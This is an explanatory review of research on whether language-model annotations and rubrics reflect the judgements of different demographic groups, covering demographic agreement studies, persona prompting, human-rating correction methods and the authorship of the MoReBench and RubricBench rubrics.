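### Whose judgements the model's labels match

Where a prompt leaves room for interpretation, a model could favour the judgement of one group over another. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all released in 2024. Each model labelled texts from four datasets with three different prompts, which produced 75,223 labels in total. A regression then estimated whether a model was more likely to give the same label as annotators from one group than as other annotators:

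| Dataset | College-educated | Men | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts | Less agreement | Less | Less |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Less | Less (GPT-4o mini only) | More |
| Politeness of emails | More | Less | More |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | Not significant | More | Not recorded |

Some of the differences for politeness were not significant either. The three models were mostly biased in the same direction within a dataset, but the direction changed between datasets, so they had no general bias towards graduates, men or white people.

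The differences were also small. The study expresses them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 apparently means no preference. If these were calculated from the regression's odds ratios, as seems likely, 0.55 would mean that a model agreeing with 60 per cent of one group's labels would agree with about 65 per cent of the other's. The amount of disagreement among human annotators about a text predicted the model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

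The paper's conclusion that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern" when language models label data goes too far. Recorded traits explain only a few per cent of the variation in most human labels, so even a model that copied one group's average judgement exactly would appear to agree with other groups nearly as often as with that group. The analysis also pooled all the texts in each dataset, which can hide group differences that run in opposite directions on, say, racist posts and swearing, and it did not cover politics or age.

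Newer results show that a model's errors can differ by age group. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. They used each model's labels to estimate each age group's average rating. GPT-5.2's estimate was off by 14 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34, 18 for those aged 35 to 49, and 28 for those aged 50 or over.

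These errors in group averages can't be compared directly with the agreement figures above. The model was also far off for every age group, so some of the error comes from it using the rating scale differently from people in general. Only about 110 of the 1,000 ratings came from people aged 50 or over, and a few unusually strict or lenient raters could account for much of the difference.

### Asking the model to answer as someone else

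The cheapest way to add missing viewpoints is *persona prompting*, which means instructing the model to label a comment as, for example, a conservative woman of 60 would. Giorgi and colleagues tried this on Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset with about 136,000 labels. For each label, they gave the model the annotator's recorded traits and asked it to label the same post. They tested four small open models, with between 3.8 and 10.7 billion parameters, and took their main results from the largest, SOLAR.

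The researchers looked at 1,950 pairings of an annotator trait with a trait of the people a post targets, such as Christians labelling posts about bisexual people. Human annotators with the trait labelled posts significantly differently from other annotators in 900 pairings, while the personas did so in 65. For example, human annotators with a high-school degree tended to flag more hate than others, and those with a doctorate tended to flag less.

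In 36 combinations, both humans and personas showed a significant difference, but the strength and direction of the humans' differences were essentially unrelated to those of the personas (correlation −0.105). With only 36 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.2, which still rules out a close match. The Christian personas, for example, strongly under-reported hate against bisexual people.

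The count of 900 for humans may be too high, because the significance test treats each person's labels (about 17 on average) as independent. Personas may therefore have missed fewer real group differences than the two counts suggest, but the differences they did produce would be no more accurate.

Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, used posts that people had rated in Sap and colleagues' studies. They started with short descriptions of fictional people, such as a receptionist who hates fake news, and inserted the word "black" or "conservative". Two small models then rated the posts from 1 (not toxic) to 5:

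| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Qwen2 7B | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral 7B | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black | Qwen2 7B | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral 7B | 4.51 | 4.58 |

The human studies suggest that conservative personas should rate the anti-Black posts lower and the dialect higher. Three of the four rows fit this pattern, but the gaps are tiny. The exception is Mistral on the anti-Black posts, where the differences were in the opposite direction. Only Qwen2's shifts from the original personas on the anti-Black posts were statistically significant.

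The personas did differ sharply on a few posts that use a reclaimed slur. Qwen2's Black personas rated one of these, a friendly greeting, 2.3 points less toxic than its conservative personas did. Conservatives in Sap and colleagues' study also objected to this slur, so the models reproduced a well-known disagreement about one word but little of the broader difference over racist posts.

Giving a model varied personas makes its labels more varied. When Fröhling and colleagues used 1,000 different persona descriptions, agreement with the human majority varied far more than when they ran the same prompt 1,000 times without a persona. But the added variety did not make the labels more accurate as a whole, since majority votes came no closer to the human majority as the number of personas rose to 100.

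Persona labels can still be useful as extra training data, according to Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They first measured how far the labels were from real annotators' ratings, on average. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of four models overall, beat a baseline that always guesses the dataset's mean rating on three of five datasets:

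| Dataset | Always guessing the mean | Llama 3.3 70B with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI conversations (1 to 3) | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Toxicity (1 to 5) | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| Offensiveness (1 to 5) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness (1 to 5) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Doctors' communication with patients (1 to 5) | 0.87 | 1.02 |

The comparison did not include a prompt without a persona, so it can't show whether the personas contributed anything to the model's successes.

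Xu and colleagues then added persona labels to the human ones when training a model to predict individual annotators' ratings. The added labels improved predictions for offensiveness and safety, made little difference for politeness, and did not help for doctors' communication, where raters relied heavily on their own experience of health care. Randomly chosen personas generally worked better than personas chosen for their contrasting outlooks. If the personas had been supplying missing views, the deliberately varied selection should have worked at least as well, so the benefit may have come mainly from having more labels.

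Most of these experiments used small, older models, and a more capable model might imitate groups better, but the results for newer models aren't encouraging. Across the eight models that Mehrotra and colleagues tested, persona prompts gave the least consistent results of three prompting methods and were often the worst. For people aged 50 or over, GPT-5.2's error in the offensiveness task was 28.4 points with a persona and 27.9 without.

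### Correcting the model with some human ratings

Mehrotra and colleagues instead treat the model's labels as a rough draft and correct them with human ratings from each group. In its simplest form, the correction is

group's average = model's average on all texts + average of (human rating − model's rating) on the texts that people rated

Suppose the model's ratings average 2.8, and people over 50 rate a random sample of the same texts 1.0 point lower than the model does. The estimated average for people over 50 is then 1.8.

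The new part of the method is how it chooses which human ratings to collect:

1. Collect a first batch of human ratings at random.
2. Train a second model to predict the size of the language model's errors from a rater's demographics.
3. Collect more ratings from the groups with the largest predicted errors, and update the predictions after each batch.
4. Weight every rating by the inverse of its chance of selection. A rating with a one-in-five chance counts five times, so that oversampling a group doesn't distort the result.

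The researchers used 200 human ratings out of 1,000 for each task and repeated the process 20 times. The table shows GPT-5.2's average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, 50+ | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.1 | 27.9 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Model with examples | 14.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 | 16.3 |
| Model with personas | 19.7 | 28.4 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
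| Correction, ratings chosen at random | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Correction, ratings chosen by predicted error | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

Human ratings greatly reduced the errors for offensiveness. Compared with choosing those ratings at random, choosing them by predicted error lowered the error for the oldest group by only 0.4 points and raised the average error by 2.2 points. For politeness, the model alone did almost as well for the oldest group as the full method. That group supplied only about 12 of the 200 human ratings, too few for a precise correction. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't beat random selection on average, and recommend it when the main concern is the groups that the model represents worst.

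In simulations, using predicted error to choose which ratings to collect from people helped only when the human budget covered at least 20 per cent of the data. Collecting that many human ratings is expensive for a large dataset.

The method corrects a group's average rating over many texts, not the label on each text. It suits a researcher who wants to know how polite older people find a company's emails overall, but not a team training a toxicity classifier, which needs a label for every comment.

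### Who writes the rubrics

None of the 53 philosophers who wrote the rubrics in *MoReBench* came from Africa, South America or the Middle East. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could remove the author's quirks, but was less likely to correct assumptions that philosophers with similar training share.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used only nine annotators, a mix of practitioners in the relevant fields and doctoral candidates in computer science or related subjects, to write rubrics for 1,147 requests to AI systems, mostly about coding, science and general chat. Each request comes with two answers, one of which people had preferred. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then kept the criteria on which the two agreed and removed any that were "subjective, ambiguous, or non-essential". This filtering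 is sensible for checking code, but on a moral task it would remove many of the criteria on which people from different backgrounds disagree.

Language models chose the preferred answer much more often with the human rubrics than with their own. GPT-5.1 chose it 82.9 per cent of the time with a human rubric and 54.6 per cent with one it had written, and six other models gained between 22 and 27 percentage points from using the human rubrics. On 100 of the examples, human judges were also more accurate with human rubrics (92 per cent) than with rubrics written by Gemini (61 per cent).

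The gap was widest for safety. One request was for a detailed description of a celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a polite refusal, while the model's rubric checked whether the answer included the requested details. Most people would probably agree with the human rubric, but its criteria reflect a policy about what an AI system should refuse to write. High accuracy shows that the annotators' policy matched the preferences in the dataset. People with a different view of acceptable fiction might have written other criteria.

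Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a far more favourable conclusion about rubrics written by models. They gave language models the same task as the philosophers behind *MoReBench*, and measured how much of the philosophers' content the models' rubrics covered for 100 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 88.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6 per cent. In *RubricBench*, by contrast, five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria.

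The two studies differ in their tasks and in how they decided whether a model's criterion matched a human one. Zhu and Lazar counted a human criterion as covered if the model's rubric expressed the same underlying moral point. Zhang and colleagues required the model's criterion to accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one. They also counted superfluous criteria, and found that 54 to 76 per cent of the model's criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Measuring coverage alone favours long lists. In Zhu and Lazar's study, even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' content, which suggests that the test was lenient or that most of the considerations were familiar.

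Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They used GPT-5.4, one of the models compared, to help decide which criteria were unique. It had the highest ratio of model-only to philosopher-only criteria (741 to 167), so it may have favoured its own wording.

The wording of criteria had a large effect on scores. Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 per cent of the philosophers' rubric items broke the benchmark's requirement that items be general. After they rewrote these items, models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. This supports the task-design view, since neither the rubric authors' expertise nor the models' answers had changed.

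These comparisons are between human authors and models, so they can't show whether conservatives and liberals, or philosophers and people without a degree, would write different rubrics. Coverage would be a poor measure of those differences because it measures whether a consideration appears in a rubric, but not how much weight the author gives it. Two authors could both list "contains profanity" and "expresses support for a cause" and still label "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" differently, because one gives more weight to the profanity and the other to the support.
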